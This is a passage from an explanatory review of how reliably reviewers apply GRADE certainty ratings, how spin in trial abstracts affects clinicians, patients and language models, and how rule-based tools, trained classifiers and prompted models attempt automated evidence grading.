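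This helps to explain a conflict in the literature. *Automating Quality Assessment of Medical Evidence in Systematic Reviews* (Šuster, Baldwin and colleagues, 2023) lists imprecision among the reasons that reviewers assign most consistently. Reviewers are consistent when reading an interval off a page, but experienced reviewers did poorly when deciding whether the interval was too wide for the question at hand.

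The most favourable results come from GRADE's own developers. Mustafa, Santesso and colleagues (2013), in *The GRADE approach is reproducible in assessing the quality of evidence*, asked ten students of research methods and 15 members of the GRADE Working Group to rate 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. For two raters, reliability rose from 0.31 to 0.66 among the students and from 0.27 to 0.72 among the members. These figures look far better than the others, but they probably measure something else, the reliability of two raters' grades averaged together. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters:

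rₖ = k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r)

where r is the reliability of one rater. If two raters reach 0.66, r is 0.49, and the formula predicts 0.74 for three raters and 0.80 for four. If two reach 0.72, r is 0.56, and the predictions are 0.79 and 0.84. The paper's results for three and four raters match these predictions to within 0.01. A single rater's reliability was therefore probably about 0.5, and Meader and colleagues also describe the agreement between individuals in that study as moderate. By the same conversion, a single rater's general impression had a reliability below 0.2. GRADE seems to have helped a great deal, although part of the gain may have come from looking at the evidence a second time.

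Review teams sometimes report how closely their raters agreed. The raters for *Efficacy of different intensities of percutaneous electrolysis for musculoskeletal pain* reached a kappa of 0.85. They used a fixed rule to convert the number of serious problems into a grade, which removes much of the judgement. Such a rule makes ratings repeatable even if the rule is poor.

### Colleagues, separate teams and novices

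Two trained raters on the same review share a protocol and, if they are careful, a threshold. They have usually discussed a few examples before starting. Their kappa measures how consistently they apply their shared reading of the rules, so it can be high even if another team would have read the rules differently.

In the AHRQ study, partners gave the same grade only 46 percent of the time before they conferred. Each pair then settled on one grade, but agreement between pairs was hardly better than it had been between individuals. Discussion should have removed many careless errors, so the small gain suggests that the pairs interpreted the rules differently. Mustafa and colleagues also found that consensus ratings were no more reliable than individual ones. AHRQ's later guidance, *Grading the strength of a body of evidence*, still held that no single approach to grading suits all reviews.

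Agreement also depends on the type of evidence. Berkman, Lohr and colleagues (2013) conclude in *Interrater reliability of grading strength of evidence*, the journal version of the AHRQ study, that reviewers agree least when they must combine trials with non-randomised studies, when trials measure an outcome in different ways, and when the evidence seems to show no difference. Agreement was substantial on the one exercise that came with a pooled estimate, where 64 percent of individuals and 73 percent of pairs graded the strength of evidence as moderate.

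There is little evidence that novices rate less reliably than experts. In Mustafa and colleagues' study, students were about as reliable as the people who wrote the system. In the AHRQ study, less experienced reviewers agreed with the most popular grade more often than veterans did, although few of the differences between subgroups were statistically significant. This may be because beginners follow the written instructions, while experts use their own judgment about when to depart from them. These studies don't show how an untrained doctor would do, since even their novices were students of research methods or professional reviewers.

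### What disagreement does to a model's score

Suppose that every body of evidence has one right grade, and that each of two raters finds it with probability a. When a rater errs, the wrong grade is equally likely to be any of the other three, and the two raters' errors are independent. They agree if both are right or if both make the same mistake:

agreement = a² + (1 − a)² / 3

With a = 0.8, two raters would agree 0.64 + 0.013, or about 65 percent, of the time. A perfect model scored against one of these raters would get 80 percent, because the rater is wrong on the other 20 percent. A model exactly as good as the raters would get 65 percent, which might seem mediocre to a reader who did not know how often the raters agreed with each other.

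If all four grades are equally common, the calculation also works in reverse, with a = (1 + 3√κ) / 4. Very roughly, the kappa of 0.44 for bronchiolitis implies that a perfect model would score about 75 percent against one of those raters, and the 0.18 for hip fracture implies about 57 percent. Rater error this large could hold a good model's score down to 60 or 70 percent, but it could hardly explain a score below guessing, such as the median of 22.2 percent that Tayebi Arasteh reported for open-weight models.

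Developers can raise the ceiling by using several raters. If three independent raters vote, at least two of them will choose the right grade about 90 percent of the time. Šuster and colleagues, who trained a system on published Cochrane ratings, had no such votes to draw on, and they think it likely that inconsistent ratings lowered its score. (A later section covers that system, along with agreement between people and models on risk of bias.)

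The assumptions fail in several ways, some more damaging than others. Unevenly spread errors make little difference. If every mistake were one level too generous, the agreement in the example would be 68 percent instead of 65.

Shared errors matter much more. Raters who trained together or read the same misleading abstract may make the same mistakes. In the extreme case, two raters always agree but are both wrong on 20 percent of outcomes. A perfect model would then score only 80 percent, while a model that had learned their mistakes could score 100 percent. High agreement between raters therefore doesn't guarantee a sound answer key, and a model can exceed the supposed ceiling by copying the raters' errors.

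Some outcomes are also harder to rate than others. If the raters are always right on half the outcomes and right 60 percent of the time on the other half, their average accuracy is still 80 percent, but they agree with each other on 71 percent of outcomes. Almost all the errors in the answer key are then in the hard cases, where a clinician would most want help.

A useless model can look good when most ratings fall in the same grade. Yarar, Addis and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns of Using Large Language Models in Health Care Research and Practice*, rated the certainty of 42 earlier reviews, and 33 of the ratings were very low. A program that always answered "very low" would match 79 percent of the ratings, about the same as the perfect model in the example. Its kappa score would be zero, showing no agreement beyond chance.

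The most basic assumption, that a single right grade exists, does not always hold. For the Shanchol vaccine after two years, grades of high and moderate were both defensible, depending on the smallest benefit that a health ministry cared about. Two raters who use different thresholds for that benefit can disagree without either being wrong. A model cannot match both, and it cannot reliably match either one without information about which threshold that rater used.

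### Whether the ratings predict anything

Raters could agree perfectly on grades that don't predict whether estimates will stay stable. Gartlehner and colleagues found high-grade estimates less stable than experts expected, and described the grades' predictive validity as "low" in the title of their 2016 article. The high-grade result rests on only 17 estimates. If 12 of them stayed stable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47 to 87 percent, so chance could explain the gap from the expected 86 percent. The later Cochrane figure, 27 of 29, has an interval from about 78 to 98 percent. Together, the two studies give reasonable support to the top grade.

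The evidence supports the lower grades less well. In both studies, estimates near the bottom of the scale remained stable more often than their grades suggest, and in the Cochrane reviews, estimates rated very low were more stable than those rated low.

Disagreement between raters may be part of the reason. Suppose ideal raters would divide a set of results into two equal groups, with 95 percent of results staying stable in one and 50 percent in the other. If real raters put one result in five into the wrong group, the figures become 86 and 59 percent. The grades still predict stability, but the gap shrinks from 45 points to 27. Random errors like these can narrow the gap but would not be expected to reverse it.

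The definition of stability probably matters too, since the Cochrane study relied partly on statistical significance. A result from a few tiny trials is often non-significant, and it may stay that way after another tiny trial even if no one has learned much about the treatment.

Stability is also a better test of certainty under some definitions than others. Under AHRQ's definition, a high grade means that further research is very unlikely to change reviewers' confidence in the estimate, which is close to a forecast. GRADE's threshold-based definition is less like a forecast. If an estimate fell from a 40 percent reduction in risk to a 25 percent reduction, a rating of certainty that there was any benefit at all would still have been right. A fairer test would record each review's threshold and check whether later estimates stayed on the same side of it.

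### Transparency as a defence

Atkins and colleagues wrote after GRADE's pilot that some subjectivity is unavoidable, and GRADE's developers have never claimed that raters will always agree. The system was meant to balance simplicity with "full and transparent consideration of all important issues". The official guidance in *GRADE guidelines 1* (2011) therefore recommends tables that show the size of each effect, its rating and, in the fuller version, detailed reasons for that rating. A reader who disagrees with a reviewer's threshold can then find the judgement and change it.

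This is a good answer to the criticism that GRADE is subjective. Unstructured expert opinion is subjective too, and Mustafa and colleagues' raters agreed far less when they relied on general impressions. The answer is weaker when the written reasons do not explain the grade, as with the five pairs who recorded the same judgements about nausea but gave three different grades.

Readers also need to see the reasons for a rating to judge how reliable it is. Someone who gets only the word "moderate" from a summary or a chatbot cannot tell whether the reviewer was worried about unblinded trials or a wide confidence interval, or whether another team would have said "low". In *Evidence Mapping, Certainty Appraisal, and Acupoint Prescription Pattern Mining of Acupuncture*, an overview of treatments for swallowing problems after stroke, two reviewers re-rated every outcome because the original teams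 might have applied GRADE with different degrees of strictness.

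## Spin in trial abstracts and its effect on human and machine readers

Reviewers base certainty ratings on trial reports, but investigators sometimes spin those reports, deliberately or through carelessness, making a treatment look better than its results justify. Spin probably does the most damage in the abstract, because full articles are often behind paywalls and many busy doctors read only the abstract. Software that searches the medical literature may also have access only to the abstract.

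### The main forms of spin

*Influence of the statistical significance of results and spin on readers’ interpretation* (Jankowski, Boutron and Clarke, 2022) describes an experiment based on an invented trial, in which 120 people with chronic back pain took one of two fictional drugs, Naranex or Bulofil. Disability fell by 1.31 points more with Naranex on a 24-point scale (confidence interval −0.08 to 2.70). The interval includes zero, so the difference was not statistically significant, and the plain version of the abstract reported it that way.

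For the spun version, they changed the title to claim that Naranex had improved patients' condition, and added favourable results for two subgroups, women and people who took their tablets as directed. They used phrases such as "much better" and described side effects as less common with Naranex, although the difference was not statistically significant (5 of 63 people, against 6 of 57 on Bulofil; P = 0.89). In the conclusion, they suggested that the drug might also work for other kinds of chronic pain.

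*Detecting Spin in Clinical Trials with Large Language Models* (Ajdovec, Robnik-Šikonja and Šuster, 2026) uses an established classification of three types of spin, and the Naranex abstract contains all of them. Picking out the favourable subgroups is misleading reporting, claiming that the results support the drug's effectiveness is inappropriate interpretation, and mentioning other kinds of pain is inappropriate extrapolation.

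Investigators can also switch outcomes. For example, a team that planned to judge a treatment by both pain and knee movement might report only pain. Another way to spin a result is to compare patients with their own earlier condition instead of with the control group. Investigators could truthfully write that Naranex reduced disability by 4.87 points, but leave out that the control group, which took Bulofil, improved by 3.56 points.

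Claims of equivalence are harder to spot. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reprints the abstract of a trial that compared fulvestrant with anastrozole, an established drug, in 400 women with advanced breast cancer. The investigators wrote that fulvestrant was "as effective as" anastrozole at delaying progression. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates of progression in the two groups, was 0.92, with a confidence interval from 0.74 to 1.14, so the result is compatible with a rate anywhere from 26 percent lower to 14 percent higher with fulvestrant. To show that two drugs are equivalent, investigators have to rule out any difference large enough to matter, not just fail to find one.

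In non-randomised studies, a common form of spin is causal language, such as writing that a treatment "reduced" deaths when the study shows only that treated patients died less often. Lazarus, Haneef and colleagues (2015), in *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies*, also graded the severity of the spin in each conclusion. They rated it low if the investigators expressed uncertainty and recommended further trials, moderate if the investigators did only one of these, and high if the investigators did neither.

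### How common it is

In 2010, Isabelle Boutron's team published the first systematic count of spin. They examined 72 reports of randomised trials with non-significant primary outcomes and found spin in the conclusions of 42 abstracts (58 percent). *Level and Prevalence of Spin in Published Cardiovascular Randomized Clinical Trial Reports* (Khan, Lateef and colleagues, 2019) found spin in 57 percent of 93 abstracts. It appeared in the conclusions of 45 abstracts, the results of 38 and the titles of 10 reports.

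Reported rates of spin vary widely between studies. *Abstracts of randomized controlled trials in pediatric dentistry* reports spin in 40 of 51 abstracts (78 percent), while Lockyer, Hodgson and colleagues (2013), in *“Spin” in wound care research*, found it in 17 of 27 (63 percent). *Reporting of primary endpoint and associated spin in randomized myeloma trials* (2026) reports spin in 25 of 71 trials of treatments for myeloma, a blood cancer (35 percent). In 20 of the 25, the investigators used optimistic language, such as calling a non-significant result "encouraging" or describing a "trend toward improvement". In 12 they emphasised secondary outcomes, and 11 trials had more than one kind of spin.

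Part of this variation is chance. The 95% confidence interval for the wound-care rate runs from about 44 to 78 percent, which includes the cardiovascular rate. The myeloma interval, from about 25 to 47 percent, barely reaches the lower end of the cardiovascular interval, so the difference between myeloma and cardiovascular trials is probably real.

The measured rate of spin also depends on how it is defined. *Linguistic spin in randomized controlled trials about age-related macular degeneration* counted wording alone and still found spin in 61 of 96 abstracts. Its most common category was calling a benefit "significant" without giving a P value or confidence interval, which some auditors would consider incomplete reporting rather than spin. Velde, van Heteren and colleagues (2021), in *Spin in Published Reports of Tinnitus Randomized Controlled Trials*, define spin as reporting that could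 mislead readers by being more optimistic than the results justify. Two auditors could easily apply such a broad definition differently. Lazarus and colleagues, whose definition included causal language, found spin in 107 of 128 abstracts of non-randomised studies.

Fields also differ in how clearly investigators name a primary outcome. In 28 of the 51 dentistry trials, the auditors had to infer the primary outcome from the sample size calculation. If they guessed wrong, they could mistake an honest report for a spun one. Most of these audits cover only trials that missed their primary outcome, so their spin rates do not apply to medical abstracts in general.

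### What spin does to human readers

Researchers have studied how common spin is far more than they have tested its effects. *'Spin' in published biomedical literature* (Chiu, Grundy and Bero, 2017) reviewed 35 reports, only two of which examined how spin affects readers.

The best-known experiment is SPIIN, which Boutron's team published in 2014. The team took 30 abstracts of cancer trials with non-significant primary outcomes and spin in their conclusions, and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned 300 clinicians with research experience to read one abstract, either with or without the spin, and rate from 0 to 10 how likely "treatment A" was to benefit patients. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reports an average rating of 3.6 with spin and 2.9 without. The difference was 0.71 points (confidence interval 0.07 to 1.35).

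The effect is small, and the lower end of the interval is close to zero. The clinicians rated the trials with spun abstracts as less rigorous (4.5 against 5.1), but they were more interested in reading the full articles (5.1 against 4.3).

Patients reacted more strongly to spin in the news. In *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news* (2019), Boutron, Haneef and colleagues recruited 900 people, mostly patients, from an online health community. Each read one news story about a drug, either as published or rewritten without spin, and rated from 0 to 10 how likely the drug was to benefit patients.

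Spin raised the average rating by 1.7 points for stories about animal or laboratory studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 for later randomised trials. People who read the spun stories rated drugs from animal and laboratory studies at 7.5, and drugs from late-stage randomised trials at 7.2. The stories covered different drugs, so the comparison is loose, but it gives no sign that readers allowed for the type of evidence. The three differences also reflect more than the removal of spin, because the researchers added warnings to the rewritten stories, including one that fewer than 1 percent of drugs tested on animals or cells are approved for patients.

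Shinohara (2017) pointed out a similar problem in SPIIN. Boutron's team had changed every section of the abstracts, even adding or removing results, so readers may have responded to the information rather than the spin. Shinohara therefore gave both groups the same methods and results, including the primary outcome, and changed only the conclusions. Among 567 Japanese primary care physicians, the average rating of benefit was 4.10 with an overstated conclusion and 4.18 without one, a difference of 0.07 points (interval −0.28 to 0.42). The physicians also rated the overstated conclusions as less valid (3.88 against 4.84), and more than 60 percent had relied mainly on the results section.

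That is good evidence that a mildly overstated conclusion does not easily mislead doctors who can see the primary result, but weaker evidence about heavier spin. Only two of the five abstracts had original conclusions that mentioned nothing but the treatment's superiority. In another, the investigators stated that exercise did not relieve hot flushes and added that it might slightly improve sleep. Only 11 percent of the invited doctors opened the study's website, and those who did were probably keener readers of research than most.

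Jankowski and colleagues found a much larger effect with their back-pain abstracts. They asked 297 people, 81 percent of them students, how much they agreed that Naranex was better than Bulofil, on a scale from 1 to 7. When the result was not significant, the median answer was 1 for the plain abstract and 6 for the spun one. When they changed the result to be significant, the median was 7 with or without spin, perhaps because the scale went no higher. Their spun abstracts contained subgroup results that the plain ones lacked, so this experiment also does not separate the effect of wording from the effect of added information.

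The difference between the drugs was 1.31 points in every version. The researchers changed only the interval, from "−0.08 to 2.70" to "0.08 to 2.54", and the P value, from 0.06 to 0.04. The evidence was almost the same, yet the median answer for abstracts without spin rose from 1 to 7. Readers of the non-significant abstract without spin seem to have concluded that the drugs were equally good, which the trial did not show. According to Hemming (2022), investigators who report non-significant trials almost always misinterpret the primary result. Removing spin can therefore replace one overstatement with another, that the treatment has no effect.

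Efforts to reduce spin or correct the impressions it leaves on readers have had little success. Khanpara and Prakash (2021), in *Are physiotherapists on guard to spot spin?*, report that most physiotherapists who read a spun abstract did not notice the spin, although removing it lowered their confidence in the treatment only moderately. In *Impact of adding a limitations section to abstracts of systematic reviews*, a section on the review's weaknesses left readers' confidence in the results almost unchanged, at 4.4 out of 10 compared with 4.6 without it. *An unsuccessful initiative to reduce ‘spin’ in biomedical literature* describes a randomised trial in which an editorial intervention against spin in the conclusions of submitted abstracts had no significant effect.

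### Twenty-two models and thirty pairs of abstracts

Yun and colleagues gave the 30 pairs of abstracts from SPIIN to 22 language models. Seven were proprietary, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The others were open-weight, and seven of those were adapted for medicine. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

The researchers first explained what spin is and asked each model whether an abstract contained it. Half the abstracts did, so guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. The models averaged 0.67, and some scored about 0.50 because they gave the same answer every time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 58 of the 60 abstracts correctly, an accuracy of 0.97, and GPT-4o mini was next with 0.85. Medical training did not help, since the medical models averaged 0.63 and the general open-weight models 0.64.

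In a separate test, the models answered the same questions as the SPIIN clinicians. On average, the models rated the treatment's benefit 3.38 points higher when the abstract was spun, while the clinicians rated it 0.71 points higher. Among the models, this increase ranged from 1.24 points for BioMedGPT 7B to 6.05 for AlpaCare 7B, both small medical models. Even Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which identified almost every spun abstract when asked, rated the treatments 2.50 points higher in the spun versions.

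The models also reproduced spin in summaries for the public. Yun and colleagues asked each model to explain the abstracts in language a fifth grader could understand. Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B summarised two versions of an abstract about a treatment for children with leukaemia, one with spin and one without. It wrote from the unspun version that the treatment was no better than the regular medicine. Its summary of the spun version stated that survival was about the same with or without the treatment, but also that using it "was a good thing for survival".

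Three of the models then rated the treatments from the summaries alone. The gap between spun and unspun versions was 2.47 points when Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the rating, 3.59 with GPT-4o mini and 4.32 with OpenBioLLM 70B. From the original abstracts, the same models had gaps of 2.50, 3.57 and 4.40. By their judgement, then, simplifying the text neither diluted the spin nor made it worse. No people rated the summaries, so the effect on patients is unknown. (Models can also overgeneralise when they summarise papers without spin, which a later section covers.)

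The team tested whether the findings held outside cancer by having GPT-4o rewrite 150 spun abstracts from orthopaedics, emergency medicine and obesity research. The average gap was smaller, at 1.99 points, and detection accuracy fell to 0.60. GPT-4o may have left some of the spin in place, which would lower both figures.

### Is the comparison with people fair?

Although each clinician in SPIIN read only one abstract and each model rated both versions of all 30, their results are still comparable. The models rated each abstract in a separate prompt, so they could not compare the two versions. Because clinicians were randomly assigned to abstracts, the average difference between their ratings of the two versions estimates the same thing as a model's, though less precisely, since clinicians vary in how generously they score. The upper end of the clinicians' interval, 1.35 points, is still below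 the difference for every model except BioMedGPT 7B, so nearly all the models responded more strongly than the clinicians on these abstracts and this question.

Some of the 3.38 points may not be error. In the breast cancer example, the rewritten abstract includes two results that the spun version omits: the time until treatment failed, which did not differ significantly between the drugs, and the share of women who had died, which was 35.4 percent with fulvestrant and 33.5 percent with anastrozole. The rewrite also drops a favourable result on how many women had benefited. A rational reader might rate fulvestrant lower after reading the rewritten version because it contains more bad news.

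The clinicians saw the same differences in content, so those differences don't explain why the models responded more strongly. The models may have been more sensitive to persuasive wording, or they may have given more weight to the extra results. Shinohara's design could separate these explanations, since both versions of each abstract contain the same results. If models also showed a large gap on those abstracts, the wording would be the cause.

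Clinicians and models rated whether treatment A "would be beneficial to patients", a question with no clear right answer when a trial compares a new treatment with one that already works, as many do. If fulvestrant does about as well as anastrozole, it benefits patients, and a high score would be reasonable for both versions of the abstract. The rewritten abstract concludes that fulvestrant "was not more effective", and a model that gives a low score for that reason may be making the same mistake as Jankowski and colleagues' readers. A large gap between the two scores shows that the score depends on how the investigators present the trial, but it doesn't show which score is wrong.

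The clinicians were also unusually well qualified. They ran trials, published them or reviewed grant applications, and they gave low scores even to the spun abstracts. Patients who read news stories showed gaps of about two points, closer to those of the better models, although news stories are a different kind of text. A model that reads abstracts less critically than a cancer researcher might still do no worse than the patient who consults it.

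### Prompts that reduce the effect

Yun and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the gap. In the first, they gave the model the correct label for whether the abstract contained spin. In the second, they gave it its own earlier judgment instead. In the third, they asked it to look for spin and rate the treatment in a single answer. The table shows the gap in perceived benefit for some of the models.

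| Model | Ordinary prompt | Correct label supplied | Model's own label supplied | Detect and rate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.27 | 1.63 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 2.50 | 1.07 | 1.23 | 0.10 |
| GPT-4o | 3.13 | 1.27 | 1.93 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3 70B | 4.40 | 3.97 | 4.10 | 2.10 |
| Med42 70B | 4.83 | 3.70 | 4.50 | 3.60 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 6.00 | 3.47 | 4.63 | 1.07 |
| AlpaCare 7B | 6.05 | 1.60 | 4.33 | −1.29 |
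| Average of all 22 | 3.38 | 1.94 | 2.59 | 1.14 |

The combined prompt worked best on average, and developers could easily adopt it because it needs no outside label. But all three prompts told the model to be more sceptical of spun abstracts. A model that follows this instruction will lower its score for any abstract it considers spun, whether or not it understands the results better. AlpaCare 7B overcorrected, rating treatments lower in spun abstracts than in unspun ones.

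A model could also have a small gap without judging the evidence well. If it rated every treatment 5, for example, it would have no gap. A better test would include trials that found a real benefit, some reported plainly and some with exaggeration. It could then check whether the sceptical prompt also lowers the scores of effective treatments, which would replace one bias with another. The 30 pairs cannot be used for this check because every trial had missed its primary outcome.

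The prompts were less effective on the 150 additional abstracts. Correct labels cut the gap from 1.99 to 1.05 points, but the models' own labels, which were right only 60 percent of the time, left it at 2.00. Outside a test, nobody supplies the correct label, so the usefulness of a warning depends on how well the model can detect spin.

### Finding spin through a model's mistakes

A language model's mistakes can help identify misleading text. Koechli, Dennstädt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Supporting Clear Writing and Detecting Spin*, reasoned that a conclusion is probably misleading if a model classifies a failed trial as successful after reading only the conclusion, but classifies it correctly after reading the whole abstract. They collected 250 two-group cancer trials, each with one primary outcome, from seven leading journals. Two of the researchers judged that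 146 trials had met their primary outcome and 104 had not. Three OpenAI models then made the same judgment about each trial from different parts of its abstract.

The best model, o1, classified 92 percent of trials correctly from the conclusion alone and 97 percent from the title and abstract. It mistook ten failed trials for successes when it saw only the conclusion, but classified them correctly from the full abstract. In six of these, the investigators had left the primary outcome out of the conclusion. In a seventh, they reported an improvement in the primary outcome for a subgroup, and in an eighth, they mixed primary and secondary outcomes without distinguishing them.

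The last two were false alarms. The investigators had clearly stated which treatment did better, but o1 could not identify it as the control treatment from the conclusion. For comparison, the researchers examined ten failed trials that o1 had classified correctly. Only one of their conclusions omitted the primary result for all patients, highlighting a favourable subgroup instead.

Eight useful warnings out of ten is a good rate for an editor who can check each one in a minute, but the method probably misses a lot of spin. If spin were as common in the 104 failed trials as in the myeloma or cardiovascular trials, about 37 to 59 of them would have it. The true number may be lower in these journals, but a method that flags an abstract only when the model gets the result wrong will miss milder spin, such as calling a failed result "encouraging".

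The experiment also suggests that the wording of the question matters a great deal. GPT-4o correctly judged from the title and abstract whether a trial had met its primary outcome in 93 percent of cases. When Yun and colleagues asked it how beneficial a treatment would be, its answers differed by 3.13 points between spun and unspun versions. The two results are not directly comparable, because the abstracts were different and those in SPIIN were chosen because they were spun. Still, developers might do better to have a model identify the primary outcome and its result before it gives an opinion of the treatment.

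Detecting outcome switching requires comparing the outcome that investigators planned with the one they reported. Ajdovec and colleagues tested four small open-weight models on 2,496 pairs of outcomes that a human annotator had marked as matching or different. The task requires medical knowledge. For example, "glycaemic control" matches HbA1c, a blood-sugar measurement, but "systolic BP" does not match "blood pressure" because it covers only one of the two usual readings.

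The best combination, a majority vote of three models, was right 90 percent of the time, but always answering "different" would have been right about 79 percent of the time. The vote found 79 percent of the true matches, and 76 percent of the pairs it marked as matching did match. Older language models that other researchers had trained for this task did better, although on an easier version of the data that included duplicates. When Ajdovec and colleagues asked the models to explain their answers, more than half of the explanations were useful, but about one in ten contained invented information.

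This study appeared in October 2026, but its models, like those of Yun and Koechli, date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may well resist spin better, especially if they reason through the results before answering. Yun and colleagues' ordinary prompt allowed only a number. Repeating the test with 2026 models would be easy because the 30 pairs are public, but the models may have seen those abstracts in training. A stronger test would use newly written pairs in which both abstracts report the same results.

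## Automated ratings of certainty

A certainty rating covers a whole body of evidence, whereas the models in the spin experiments read one abstract at a time and gave an opinion of one treatment. Researchers have tried to automate these ratings by writing the rating rules into a program, by training a classifier on reviewers' published ratings, and by giving a general-purpose language model the evidence and written instructions.

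| | Fixed rules | Trained classifier | Prompted language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Facts and judgements about the trials, from a person or from extraction software | Numbers, categories and text from a review | Trial reports or extracted data, plus instructions |
| Steps | Compare each input with a cut-off, then deduct levels | Apply patterns that went with each grade in past reviews | Answer questions about the text, then write a judgement |
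| Output | A grade and the rule behind each deduction | A grade or a list of reasons, without an explanation | A grade and a written explanation |
| Typical failure | Ignores context that a reviewer would consider | Copies reviewers' habits and misses rare problems | Gives a judgement that does not follow from its own answers |

### Fixed rules

*Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* describes an early program, the semi-automated quality assessment tool (SAQAT) of 2015. A person answers a standard set of questions, and SAQAT then uses a Bayesian network, a set of linked probabilities, to work out how likely each GRADE level is. The person still makes the hard judgements, but automating the last step is useful because reviewers in the AHRQ study sometimes made the same component judgements and still chose different grades. A program with fixed rules would give the same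 grade whenever the component judgements were the same.

URSE automates more of the work, using an adaptation of GRADE for reviews of randomised trials. *Toward automating GRADE classification* (Oliveira dos Santos, Belo and colleagues, 2025) compared its ratings with human ones for 115 Cochrane reviews. The two sets of ratings matched 63.2 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.44, the same kappa that Hartling and colleagues' experienced reviewers reached with each other on bronchiolitis.

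The researchers also report URSE's accuracy on four components. It was 0.97 for imprecision, which URSE assesses from the number of participants, 0.90 for inconsistency, which it assesses from I², 0.98 for the quality of the review's own methods, and only 0.73 for risk of bias. If errors in the four were independent and any one of them made the grade wrong, URSE would match the human rating 62 percent of the time (0.97 × 0.90 × 0.98 × 0.73). This is close to the actual 63.2 percent, but that may be a coincidence, since some errors would leave the grade unchanged. With perfect accuracy on risk of bias, the weakest component, the same calculation gives 86 percent, although inconsistent human ratings would probably keep the real figure lower.

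A program can also extract every number correctly and still base its rating on the wrong measure. The number of participants does not show whether a confidence interval crosses a threshold, and the two-year interval for Shanchol was wide even though the trials were large. A cut-off for I² would at least treat Shanchol and Dukoral alike, but it would also mark down the knee injection trials whichever threshold the reviewers had chosen. Oliveira dos Santos and colleagues themselves advise against full automation because GRADE relies on subjective judgement and on understanding how the evidence was produced.

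The GRADE Working Group is developing an official tool, GRADErater. *AI-enabled GRADE* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven principles for it. The tool must comply with current GRADE guidance, be transparent, have human oversight, apply explicit decision rules, be easy to use, be understandable and improve continuously. The team used official GRADE sources to draw up rules for each reason for rating down certainty, and GRADE experts validated them. The rules cover comparisons of two treatments and network meta-analyses, which compare several treatments at once.

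A first version of GRADErater is online, and the team is evaluating its rules and interface. They will then revise it and present it to the Working Group before seeking formal approval. They plan to add generative AI later, along with versions in other languages and a link to GRADEpro, a program reviewers use to make GRADE tables. The experts' validation should ensure that the rules reflect the guidance, but only a comparison with independent ratings can show how well the tool performs on real reviews.

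### Classifiers trained on past reviews

Šuster and colleagues took the opposite approach with EvidenceGRADEr, which they trained on 13,440 bodies of evidence from 2,252 Cochrane reviews. They extracted the grades from the reviews' summary tables and searched the footnotes for the reasons for downgrading, counting a word such as "heterogeneity" as inconsistency. They dropped cases in which the number of levels deducted did not match the grade. Most mismatches occurred because their software had missed a reason. However, the filter may have also removed cases in which reviewers departed from the usual arithmetic, which would make the data more consistent than real ratings.

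The system handles numbers, categories and text separately. A small neural network processes the numbers, such as the number of participants and the limits of the confidence interval. Another component converts categories, such as the medical field, into lists of numbers. SciBERT, a small language model trained on scientific papers, processes text, including the review's abstract and conclusions. A final layer combines the results and predicts either the reasons for rating down or the overall grade. The researchers tested the system on reviews they had kept out of training.

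They scored each reason with F1, which combines precision (P, the share of the system's warnings that match the reviewers') and recall (R, the share of the reviewers' warnings that the system finds):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

For risk of bias, precision was 0.68 and recall was 0.92, so F1 was 0.78. This is only slightly higher than the 0.74 that a program would get by always answering "yes". Such a program would have perfect recall, and its precision would equal the share of evidence that reviewers had marked down, p, so its F1 would be 2p / (1 + p). Reviewers had marked down 59 percent of the evidence because of risk of bias. The table gives the same comparison for every reason for marking evidence down.

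| Reason for rating down | Share of evidence | F1 if always "yes" | EvidenceGRADEr | EvidenceGRADEr without text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | 59% | 0.74 | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| Imprecision | 55% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Inconsistency | 16% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Indirectness | 10% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.24 |
| Publication bias | 5% | 0.09 | 0.39 | 0.19 |

The system's best scores therefore reflect the least learning. It learned more about indirectness and publication bias, but mostly from the text of the reviews. Cochrane reviewers often discuss the certainty of the evidence in their abstracts and conclusions, so the classifier may have picked up some of their judgments there. A team that wants a rating before writing its review would not have that text. The full system identified the exact set of reasons for downgrading the evidence in only 29 percent of cases.

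For the overall grade, the average F1 across the four levels was 0.49, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. The predictions were off by 0.77 levels on average, barely better than the 0.80 that would result from always answering "low". A second version, which treated the grades as points on a scale, reduced the average error to 0.62 levels but was worse at recognising high and very low certainty. When the researchers merged the grades into two groups, high or moderate and low or very low, F1 rose to 0.74. This division is useful because guideline panels usually reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty.

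A classifier also reflects the period and field its examples come from. When Šuster and colleagues left mental health reviews out of training and then tested the system on them, F1 for the four grades fell from 0.49 to 0.43. The training reviews appeared between 2002 and 2020, before Core GRADE, so they included no ratings made under it. Updating a classifier for new guidance takes thousands of new ratings made under that guidance, while developers of a rule-based program can quickly change a cut-off.

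### Language models and full GRADE ratings

Prompted language models don't need a training set of ratings, but researchers have mostly tested them on parts of the GRADE process. Huang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Automated tools for evidence quality assessment*, searched for studies up to February 2025 and found 20, covering 12 tools. Nine of the studies examined RobotReviewer, an older machine-learning program that assesses risk of bias. The few that tested prompted language models asked them to rate risk of bias or to check how well researchers had conducted and reported their work. None compared a prompted model's full GRADE ratings with human ones. (Tayebi Arasteh's test is a different task, because the models graded bare claims without seeing the studies.)

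*GUIDE* (2026) describes a system that attempts the full process. It extracts group sizes, outcomes and results from each article, pools the results, and assesses each study with a risk-of-bias tool suited to its design. It judges imprecision mainly by the width of the confidence interval and the sample size, and inconsistency by how much the results vary. It also considers indirectness, then combines these judgements under GRADE's rules. Two AI agents rate the evidence in parallel, and if their ratings differ, the system refers the case to human experts.

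### Risk of bias, the best-studied step

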